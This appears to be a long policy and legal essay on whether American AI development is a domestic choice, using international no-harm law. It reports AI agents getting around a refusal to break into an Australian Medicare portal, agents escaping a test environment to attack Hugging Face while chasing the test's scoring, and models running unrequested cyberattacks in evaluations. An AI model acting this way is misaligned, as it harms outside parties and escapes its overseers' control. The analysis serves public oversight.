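A defender of the companies can fairly reply that answering a poll is different from deciding policy, since people who say AI is moving too fast have not had to read a bill or accept slower growth in return. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Elected governments may reasonably conclude that having no rule is better than having a bad one. Under Stilz's idea of a shared political will, citizens can also dislike a particular result while supporting the procedure that produced it.

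Sometimes the lack of a rule is clearly a choice. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill than the one that later became law, and Governor Newsom vetoed it after months of public argument. The bill was public, he had the power to sign it, and voters knew he was responsible for the veto.

It is harder to say the same of Congress. A legislature declines to act when it knows roughly what it is allowing and could still stop it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Görgen writes that the company did not notice the intrusions, and that researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered them. Congress can hardly have accepted this risk when neither it nor the company knew the intrusions were happening.

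Even a willing majority in Congress might not be able to act soon. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, so he could block a law until January 2029 unless many Republicans broke with him. That delay would pose much the same problem as the proposed freeze on state laws, of which Fiefia said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

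The defender could answer that Americans accept a constitution with a veto in it, and that they elected Trump. Both points are true, but they only explain why companies may lawfully carry on, not whether the public has accepted each new danger in the meantime. All legislatures are slow, and the delay usually does little harm, as when Congress takes three years to require labels on AI-generated pictures. But if it takes that long to stop a company from releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the law may come too late.

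### China's state direction

China's government directs its AI industry more closely than the US government does. It regulates algorithms and training data, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes companies submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before launch. If the test were whether the state had authorized what companies build, China would meet it better than the United States.

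But the defense protects a people's choice, and Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out or campaign freely against its AI policy. They can occasionally stop a local project. In 2007, protesters in Xiamen forced officials to move a planned chemical plant, which was built in a neighboring city and later exploded twice. Like an Ohio town's vote against a data center, the protest kept a project out of one place but did not change national policy. Americans who object to national AI policy can also sue, organize and vote against the people responsible, even if the results come slowly. Neither public has clearly chosen what its companies build, but Americans have much better means of changing it.

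### How far the gap weakens the defense

The gap between the American public and the companies does little to weaken the case for an American AI industry. Most Americans want the country to develop AI, so a foreign government that demanded an end to all of it would be opposing their wishes. Self-determination is a much weaker defense of a company's decision to train or release a model that it cannot show to be safe. Although that decision is legal, the nation has not yet chosen it. No law authorizes that particular risk, the public may learn of it too late to object, and Americans have never treated economic freedom as permission to endanger other people.

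None of this gives foreigners a say. If a tenant stores explosives in an apartment without the landlord's permission, the neighbors don't gain the landlord's rights. American companies have made this decision without the public, but it still belongs to Americans. Americans are divided about involving other countries. In the Fox News poll, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently.

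People in other countries have the same grounds to object to dangerous AI development whether or not the American public chose it. If Congress approved a dangerous release with solid public support, the danger to Kenyans would be the same. The US government also could not escape responsibility by blaming the companies, since international law gives states duties over the private actors they control.

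## The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal, and which effects cross borders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Nobody in Australia had bought the agent or agreed to its use. It did little damage, but the case shows how a developer's decision can affect another country even when nobody there had a part in it.

### What happened at Services Australia

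The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The agent gained access at about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in the United States). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

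OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. A flaw like this is serious because anyone who finds it can run commands on someone else's machine.

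OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public on September 10, twelve weeks after the intrusion. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Defence Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

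By September 29 OpenAI had apologized and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologized to a parliamentary committee, White reported on October 6 in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon said the company now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reported that this monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access. The state's premier said an agent had got into a research database on crime statistics.

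On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to disclose such incidents immediately. But the recommendation was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which also reported that the government did not release the review's findings.

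### How much harm it did

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Australian officials believed that the data were totals and averages. By comparison, a 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed personal and health information about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Albanese called the Medicare intrusion minor, HeadTopics reported.

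The intrusion still did some harm. An outsider's software entered a government computer after the government had refused it access, read private files and wrote a new one, and Australian officials had to investigate and repair the flaw. Without a published review, the public has to rely heavily on OpenAI's account of what its agent did. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion at the time, so it can't easily give a complete account.

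The incident is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. The agent seems to have been trying to get statistics for its assignment, and an old portal with a serious flaw is a much easier target than a well-defended power grid. But the incident does show that an agent may try to get around a refusal, and that its developer may not notice for weeks.

A larger breach followed in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organization METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, so this case is less clearly about borders, but it shows that the Medicare intrusion was not an isolated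 event.

### How effects cross a border

Events in one country can affect another through at least four channels. Smoke and pathogens physically cross the border. An intrusion like the one in Australia happens over a computer network. Effects can also spread through the market, as when a cheaper American model takes customers from an Australian company. The fourth channel is imitation, in which a government copies another country's use of AI or feels pressure to match it.

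These channels differ in whether they require anyone in the affected country to act. An Australian company loses business to an American model only if its customers choose that model, and another country's policy spreads only if a government decides to copy it. The agent entered the portal without any Australian's cooperation, and a pathogen can infect Australians without it too.

This is partly why losing sales differs from suffering a break-in. The Australian company has a right to its computers but no right to its customers, who may take their money elsewhere. Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that people who lose a competition have "no right, either legal or moral" to protection from the suffering it causes them, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. An American company that won Australian customers by breaking into its rival's computers would have no defense under Mill's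 rule.

Economists similarly distinguish effects that work through prices from effects, such as pollution, that bypass the market. When a cheaper product lowers prices, the seller's loss is partly the buyers' gain. A break-in gives other Australians no such gain. Market losses can still be severe, especially when a whole town depends on one industry, and governments have good reasons to help people who lose their jobs. They may also restrict foreign products. These losses give Australia reasons to act at home, but don't by themselves give it authority over what an American company builds.

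How much a cross-border effect matters depends on how many people it reaches, how badly it hurts them, how likely it is and whether anyone can reverse it. The channel doesn't determine this, since an intrusion over a network can be minor while a market shift can put thousands of people out of work. International law has its own threshold for cross-border harm, but a government can weigh these factors without a court.

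It also matters whether the people affected could have avoided the effect with reasonable effort. Australia probably could have prevented this intrusion by fixing or closing the portal. The national auditor had warned two years earlier that Services Australia was unprepared for a significant cyber incident, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). After the breach, the government ordered an urgent review of outdated systems. Weak defenses do not entitle outsiders to intrude, though, and good defenses are getting harder to maintain. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reported. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) doesn't give this figure but also says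 that AI is shortening the interval.

### Six decisions

The same questions separate national decisions about AI that otherwise look equally domestic.

| Decision | Mostly stays at home | May cross the border | Can outsiders avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in schools | Teaching, cost, pupils' privacy | Imitation, some trade | Yes |
| Powering a data center | Electricity bills, water use, local pollution | Carbon emissions, fuel prices | They cannot avoid the emissions |
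| Watching the population with AI | Loss of privacy and political freedom | Imitation, surveillance of foreigners' messages | They can refuse to copy it |
| Selling a model abroad | Profit, jobs, tax | Lost business for rivals, misuse, dependence | Buyers can, but their neighbors may not be able to |
| Releasing open weights | The publisher's costs and business strategy | Any use that a downloader makes of the model | Refusing to download it gives little protection |
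| Training a frontier model | Spending, jobs, electricity use | Intrusions by agents, theft of the model | Usually not |

Schools are the clearest case for self-determination. If Kenya adopts an AI tutor, Kenyan children get the benefits and suffer from the mistakes. Other countries may copy the policy, or their companies may lose a sale to the tutor's developer, but neither effect gives those countries a serious claim to decide Kenya's policy. The doubts are mostly about which Kenyans should decide, such as parents, teachers or ministry officials, and about pupils' data if a foreign company stores it.

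Most effects of a data center's power supply also fall nearby. Australia's planned standards should make data centers underwrite new power supplies and meet requirements on energy and water, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Australians can settle how to divide those costs without asking anyone abroad. Carbon emissions from a gas plant reach everyone, but one plant's contribution is small. It is unclear how to count small contributions that become dangerous together.

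Domestic surveillance shows the limits of sorting effects by where they occur. A government might use AI to monitor every citizen, a policy that could be terrible even if it caused little harm abroad. Because the harm falls on the people who are supposed to make the choice, outsiders have weak grounds to claim a share in the decision. They may still object that the government is violating its own citizens' rights.

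Selling a model abroad involves more consent than an intrusion does, because the buyer chooses the model. Consent is more doubtful for those outside the contract, such as a company in Uganda that a criminal attacks with a model sold in Kenya.

Open weights make this problem harder because the publisher can't recall them. It is unclear how much one release adds to what criminals can already do, and whether it helps defenders more. Hugging Face's co-founder told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, The Indian Express reported. This is a good example of looser restrictions helping a victim, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

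A frontier training run that gives agents internet access is already an activity abroad, even if all its computers are in Texas and the public can't use the model yet. OpenAI was still training its models when the agent entered the Medicare portal, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. A government that reviewed models only before their release would have acted too late to prevent this. If the computers have no internet connection, far more of the risk stays within the country during training, and the main doubts are whether the isolation works and whether someone might steal the model.

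### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

Among the more serious dangers, cyberattacks by agents are the best documented, because agents have broken into real systems. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on. The model completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the test, so the figures do not show how often customers would see this behavior. They are more relevant to the Australian case, where the agent also lacked the usual safeguards.

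It is unclear how much damage such attacks could do. Defenders can use AI too, and most intrusions are reversible. An attack that closed hospitals in several countries would be much worse, but the Medicare agent did nothing on that scale.

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The companies have not ruled out that their models could help novices, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that a novice could succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks similar to steps in making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

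The trial found no clear benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. It also used models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably more capable. A skilled group might gain more from AI than beginners, or might face bottlenecks that advice cannot remove. No known epidemic has come from an AI-assisted weapon.

Loss of control is the least certain of the three. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They found early signs of the abilities this would require, but not at a high enough level for it to happen. Their report came out in February 2026, before the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

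The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that two advanced models succeeded in more than 60 percent of tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves, though the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI failed to supervise its agent, but there is no sign that the agent would have resisted being stopped. Poor supervision can let a small problem grow, but that is very different from an AI system that nobody can switch off.

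### What foreign users agree to

A defender of American independence could reply that other countries accept these risks when they buy American AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios cited more than three quarters of a billion foreign users, and that many people evidently find the products worth using. But he was promoting American exports and did not claim that these users had consented to anything.

By using a chatbot, they accept some risks. An Australian nurse who asks one to draft an email accepts that the draft may be bad, provided the company has been honest about the product. She may also accept some loss of privacy. It is hard to see how she accepts an agent's intrusion into a government portal, since she knew nothing about the agent and could not have stopped it. Under Simmons's standard, her silence is not tacit consent.

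A foreign user cannot agree to a risk on her neighbors' behalf. The roughly 750 million foreign users are only about a tenth of the people living outside the United States. Even if every Australian had canceled every AI subscription in May, the agent could still have entered the portal in June, because it was not serving an Australian customer.

The defender might answer that foreign users help pay for the training and share its benefits. This is fair, and it may give those users a duty to support reasonable safety measures or accept minor inconveniences. But paying for a product doesn't mean consenting to serious harm from making it, just as buying gasoline doesn't mean agreeing to an oil spill on your beach. The case for consent is even weaker for foreigners who don't use the AI.

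A government's purchase is better evidence of consent. Kratsios promised that American companies would build independent AI infrastructure abroad, and told potential buyers, "They build it; it's yours." A government can study the product and negotiate for security tests, prompt notice of incidents and the right to switch the system off. If a government that answers to its voters knowingly accepts a risk to its own public services, outsiders have less reason to protect it from its choice. A poor country with few alternatives has less bargaining power, so its consent is weaker.

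### Bengio's warning to the Security Council

Albanese was in New York on September 23 when he disclosed the Medicare breach. The same day, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* warned of a threat that "does not respect the borders we defend." Bengio described recent agents that had escaped containment, attacked other systems and hidden their cheating. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but acknowledged that the future was uncertain and debated.

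Bengio also said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", which is close to Dahl's all-affected principle. But a country could adopt Bengio's proposals without giving foreigners a vote. The proposals would require developers to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy, report security incidents, hold a license and carry liability insurance.

The Medicare case already supports his claim about borders in a small way. His claim that no country can contain the threat alone is true of Australia, which could not supervise OpenAI's training, but less clearly true of the United States. OpenAI could have cut its agent off from the internet, and Congress could require all American companies to do the same during dangerous tests. The United States could no longer contain the threat alone if companies elsewhere trained equally dangerous models, or if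 copies of an American model were already running abroad.

The claim about extraordinary severity needs more evidence. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio thinks serious risks arise when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. The Medicare agent had internet access and enough skill to exploit a flawed portal. Its goal was apparently ordinary research, though it used forbidden means.

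Independent evaluators could support the stronger warning by showing that agents repeatedly defeat well-maintained defenses, gain money or computing power, and keep operating after their developers try to stop them. If agents did this under realistic conditions with normal safeguards on, the evidence would be much stronger than anything seen in Australia, and it could be gathered before anyone died. If many independent teams tried and failed to produce this behavior in the most capable models, the danger would look less imminent, though a later model might still behave differently.

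Reports of real incidents would also help, but companies can only report the incidents they find. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record one intrusion by its own agent. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic, but it would be more so if outsiders could check the records.

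## Trail Smelter, the 2025 climate opinion and the legal limits on choices made at home

Australia could not send inspectors to OpenAI's offices in California, because no country may enforce its laws in another without that country's permission. International law treats countries as independent by default, but it also limits how they may use their own territory when the effects reach other countries.

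### What the law protects

Domestic jurisdiction covers the matters that international law leaves to each state. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures to keep the peace. A government could cite it against a UN agency that tried to run its AI policy. But the article applies to the UN, not to other governments, and UN members have rarely treated discussion or criticism as intervention. South Africa invoked it for decades against General Assembly resolutions on apartheid, but the Assembly kept passing them. A yearly UN meeting on AI is well within what the Charter allows.

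The rule of non-intervention restrains other governments. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that each state may freely choose its "political, economic, social and cultural system", and that other states may not coerce it over that choice. The court called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention. It also held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule. If a state may build as many missiles as it likes, it may presumably train a large AI model, so the ruling is probably the self-determination defense's best legal authority.

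Intervention requires coercion, so foreign governments may criticize American AI policy, propose a treaty or decline to buy American models without breaking the rule against intervention. Whether they may regulate American companies that sell in their markets is a separate question of jurisdiction, and other rules govern the use of force.

Domestic jurisdiction also shrinks as a state takes on obligations. In November 1921 France issued decrees that gave French nationality to many people born in Tunisia and French Morocco, including British subjects, who then faced French military service. Britain objected, and France replied that nationality was its own affair. In its 1923 opinion, the Permanent Court of International Justice agreed that nationality was in principle for each state to decide, but held that the extent of domestic jurisdiction was "an essentially relative question" that depended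 on "the development of international relations". Treaties between France and other countries bore on the dispute, so France could no longer settle it alone.

Calling AI a domestic matter therefore doesn't settle whether the developer state owes other states anything. Without a treaty, that depends on customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to.

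### The smelter at Trail

The most important customary rule here grew out of a dispute over smoke. A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, in a mountain valley on the Columbia River about seven miles from the American border. It built two 409-foot stacks, in 1925 and 1927, and expanded the plant. Its emissions rose from about 4,700 tons of sulfur a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 by 1930. The two arbitral awards in United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) describe how sulfur dioxide drifted down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

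The farmers first settled privately with the company. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage and paid some farmers. In 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the payments stopped. An older smelter on the American side had paid about 50 landowners for "smoke easements", which allowed it to send smoke over their land. An AI company could not buy consent in this way from everyone a pathogen might reach.

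The two governments then took over. A joint commission valued the damage done before 1932 at $350,000, which Canada paid. According to a United Nations summary, the commission counted damage to county property, but not the taxes the county said it had lost or the customers local businesses and professionals said they had lost. The smoke continued, and in 1935 the governments agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal made up of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman.

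In 1938 these arbitrators awarded $78,000 for damage to land since 1932. They rejected claims for livestock and town property for lack of proof, and called the merchants' lost business "too indirect, remote and uncertain". Compensating the damage to land but not the lost business fits the distinction between a cross-border intrusion and a loss of customers. The United States also claimed damages for the violation of its sovereignty, but it listed only the cost of investigating the smoke, and the arbitrators awarded nothing. That might weaken an Australian claim for the cost of investigating the Medicare intrusion, although the decision rested largely on the wording of the 1935 agreement.

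The second award, in 1941, states the famous principle that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state's territory or people by fumes, provided that the harm is serious and the proof of it is "clear and convincing". The arbitrators held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

The Trail Smelter tribunal let the smelter keep operating but, after nearly three years of experiments with balloons, aircraft and gas recorders, limited its sulfur emissions to between zero and 11 tons an hour, depending on the season, the time of day and the wind. The company had to send both governments monthly summaries of its operations. If the governments later disagreed about changing the limits, each would appoint a scientist, and the two would decide, with a third to break a deadlock.

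The arbitrators also discussed a Swiss case that is useful for thinking about AI. The canton of Solothurn complained that a shooting range in neighboring Aargau endangered its territory, and the federal court stopped the shooting. Aargau then planned improvements. Solothurn wanted all danger removed, but the court thought this went too far and let the shooting resume once the work was done. It held that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. On this view, a state owes its neighbors the same care as its own people, but not perfect safety, so the rule helps outsiders only if the state takes decent care of its own people.

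Trail Smelter is a fairly weak precedent. Canada had agreed in advance to carry out the decision, and everyone knew where the smoke came from. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions. The rule has since become much broader.

### From sea mines to the climate

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The judges held that a state must not "knowingly" let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This rule is broader than the one in *Trail Smelter* because it covers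 more than pollution.

Britain could not easily prove what Albanian officials had known, because the evidence was in Albania. The judges therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no reasonable doubt. A country harmed by an American AI agent would need similar help, since the company behind it would hold most of the records. But the judges also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines three weeks later, partly to collect them as evidence. By the same reasoning, the Australian government could not lawfully hack into OpenAI to find out what the agent had done.

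The Court stated an environmental version of the rule in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. States must ensure that activities under their control "respect the environment of other States" and of areas that belong to no state. The Court also found no comprehensive ban on using nuclear weapons, though it thought their use would generally be illegal. So the no-harm rule has never required states to give up every technology that could devastate their neighbors.

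*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and must assess an industrial project beforehand if it may have a significant adverse effect across the border. Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorizing the mills before properly informing Argentina. But the Court found no unlawful pollution and refused to order the removal of the one operating mill.

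In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to climate change in its *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025). It held that the duty applies even when many countries contribute to the harm and each one's share is hard to work out, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. The opinion was only the fifth unanimous one in the Court's nearly 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes this one as authoritative guidance on existing obligations.

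### What due diligence requires

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, which means that compliance depends on what a state did, not just on what happened. A state that took every reasonable measure has not breached the duty even if harm occurs, while a careless state may have breached it before any harm occurs. The careless state owes compensation only for damage that its carelessness caused.

The climate opinion gives the fullest account of the measures a state must take. A state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. A poor state may be excused if it cannot get this information, but a rich one will not be. A state cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore "plausible indications of potential risks". It must assess significant risks in advance, though its own law largely determines what the assessment contains. It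 needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must keep checking that they work. It must also notify and consult other states if a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to work out together how to prevent it.

These duties include regulating private companies. Governments told the Court that they could not be held responsible for what private companies emitted. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies, so nobody has to show that the companies were acting for the government.

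How much care a state owes depends on the combined probability and severity of the harm, and on the state's means. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent". Caroline Foster, a law professor in Auckland, concludes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (2025) that states must "do their utmost" to limit climate change.

### A small chance of disaster

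Stilz left open whether a small chance of catastrophe counts as significant harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts use them, and the climate opinion cites the Commission's commentary on how much care states owe.

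A one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 100 million people plausibly fits the definition. The articles do not set a minimum probability, so governments could argue for years about whether one in 10 million counts. The exact threshold has limited consequences, because a state whose activity creates such a risk has to take precautions and consult the countries exposed to it, but those countries don't get a veto.

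The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and this limit matters more for AI. The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy, so call-center workers in Manila would have no claim under the articles. A pathogen is physical, but the company that trained the model would not have released it. An intrusion over a network is harder to classify. If an agent in Texas cut the power to a hospital in Nairobi and patients died, lawyers could argue either way about whether the deaths were a physical consequence of running a program in Texas. The test file that OpenAI's agent left on an Australian server would almost certainly not qualify.

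### A training run in Texas

Suppose an American company plans to train a frontier model in Texas and let its agents use the internet. If the no-harm rule applies, the US government would have to find out the results of the company's own tests rather than wait for the company to volunteer them. It would also have to make sure that somebody assessed the danger to people abroad before training began, and it would need an enforceable law.

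The voluntary White House Accord falls well short of that. The reporting laws in California and New York help more, because international law treats the conduct of any government body, state or federal, as the country's own. But neither law lets an official stop a dangerous run.

The United States would have to warn other governments when they needed the information to protect themselves, for example if tests showed agents attacking outside computers. It wouldn't have to announce every training run. In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave the warning, and it came late.

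The *Corfu Channel* rule applies only to what a state knowingly allows. In June 2026 the US government could have said it did not know about the Medicare intrusion, since even OpenAI had not noticed it. After that intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face, any government will find it harder to claim it did not know that such incidents happen.

All this assumes that the rule covers AI, which no international court has decided. Most of the cases since *Trail Smelter* concern the environment, and breaking into a computer is not environmental harm. *Corfu Channel* is broader, but governments disagree about whether it creates a duty of care for computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The British government said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established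 a specific legal duty.

The danger is also harder to prove for AI than for climate change. The Court could set a stringent standard for climate change because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put the basic science beyond serious dispute. Researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, so for now an American official could cite credible experts on either side. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually narrow that disagreement, and if it reported a serious danger, states would find it harder to justify doing nothing.

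The climate treaties also gave the Court a temperature goal and national plans to measure a state's efforts against. No treaty sets safety conditions for training a frontier model, so a judge would have little to compare the US government's actions with except the companies' own policies and a few national laws.

### Who could bring a claim

Australia would be the obvious claimant over the intrusion into its Medicare portal, but its case would be weak because even its own prime minister called the intrusion minor. A serious attack would give it a stronger case but no obvious court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States gave notice in 1985, while Nicaragua's case was under way, that it was withdrawing its general acceptance, and China does not generally accept the Court's jurisdiction either.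 France had done much the same as the United States in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests. Unless an existing treaty covered the dispute, Australia would need Washington's consent, as Washington had needed Canada's in 1935.

The Court held that states owe their climate obligations to every other state. A country that has suffered no damage may therefore demand that a violator stop and compensate the victims, though it cannot claim money for itself. If this applied to AI, Kenya could complain about a dangerous American release before it harmed any Kenyans. A release that risked a global pandemic would be a good candidate for this rule because it would threaten everyone, but the Court's reasoning was about shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere.

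Individuals can bring international claims only if a particular treaty lets them. An Australian hospital might do better to sue the AI company for damages in an ordinary court, where it would not need to prove anything about the American government. The hospital would still have to show what the company did and how much that cost the hospital.

The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI without American consent. Small island states led the campaign that produced the request for the climate opinion. An opinion on AI would not bind the United States, but it could settle whether the no-harm rule covers computer networks and help courts and legislators elsewhere.

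### Are states already obliged to regulate?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a positive duty under international law to regulate AI development because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They base this duty on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious and irreversible harm.

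This argument addresses two of the gaps well. It doesn't depend on agreement about the probability, and the right to life protects people whether a threat reaches them through the air or over a network. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address extinction, but the right to life appears in older treaties that most states have joined.

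The climate opinion only partly supports Druzin and colleagues. The Court called precaution an integral part of due diligence, but treated it as a guide to how much care a state owes under duties it already has. They need it also to require regulation of a danger that no court has yet placed under the no-harm rule. They also note that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact legal content.

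The paper's evidence of the danger is weaker than it appears. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and adds that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or higher. The survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, and people can consider something plausible while giving it much less than a 10 percent chance. The paper seems to have merged this survey with another cited alongside it. A lower estimate would still be enough for the argument, which requires only a credible chance of catastrophe.

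The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to protect those "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long read this to exclude foreigners abroad. The committee that monitors the treaty took a wider view in 2018, concluding that states should control activities, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on life in other countries. The disagreement matters less for extinction, because Americans would die too. A duty to protect Americans could therefore require safeguards that also protect Kenyans, even if the United States owed Kenyans nothing. Such a duty would not help if a model endangered mainly people abroad.

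Enforcement also remains weak. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. When it ratified the covenant, it declared that Americans could not rely directly on these rights in its courts. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

The argument is persuasive that a government may not ignore a credible warning of mass death. It is much weaker as a case that the law requires any particular measure, such as a license for each training run. A government that required thorough testing and one that banned the most dangerous systems could both claim to have met the duty.

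### Consultation without a veto

In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, for a hydroelectric scheme, and to return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain claimed that France needed its agreement, but arbitrators rejected the claim in 1957. They held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and give reasonable weight to its interests, but that requiring Spain's consent would amount to a veto over what France did on its own territory, and that no rule gave Spain such a veto.

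The International Law Commission followed the same approach in 2001. States should seek a solution that balances their interests fairly, but if they cannot agree, the state planning the activity may go ahead, provided it takes the others' interests into account. That state may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. In AI, this exception could cover most of a company's test results.

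The law can still stop a dangerous activity. The Swiss court shut the shooting range until Aargau made it safer, and at Trail the limit on sulfur sometimes fell to zero. But the neighbors had to show that the danger was serious and that the other side had not taken proper care, because their objection alone was not enough.

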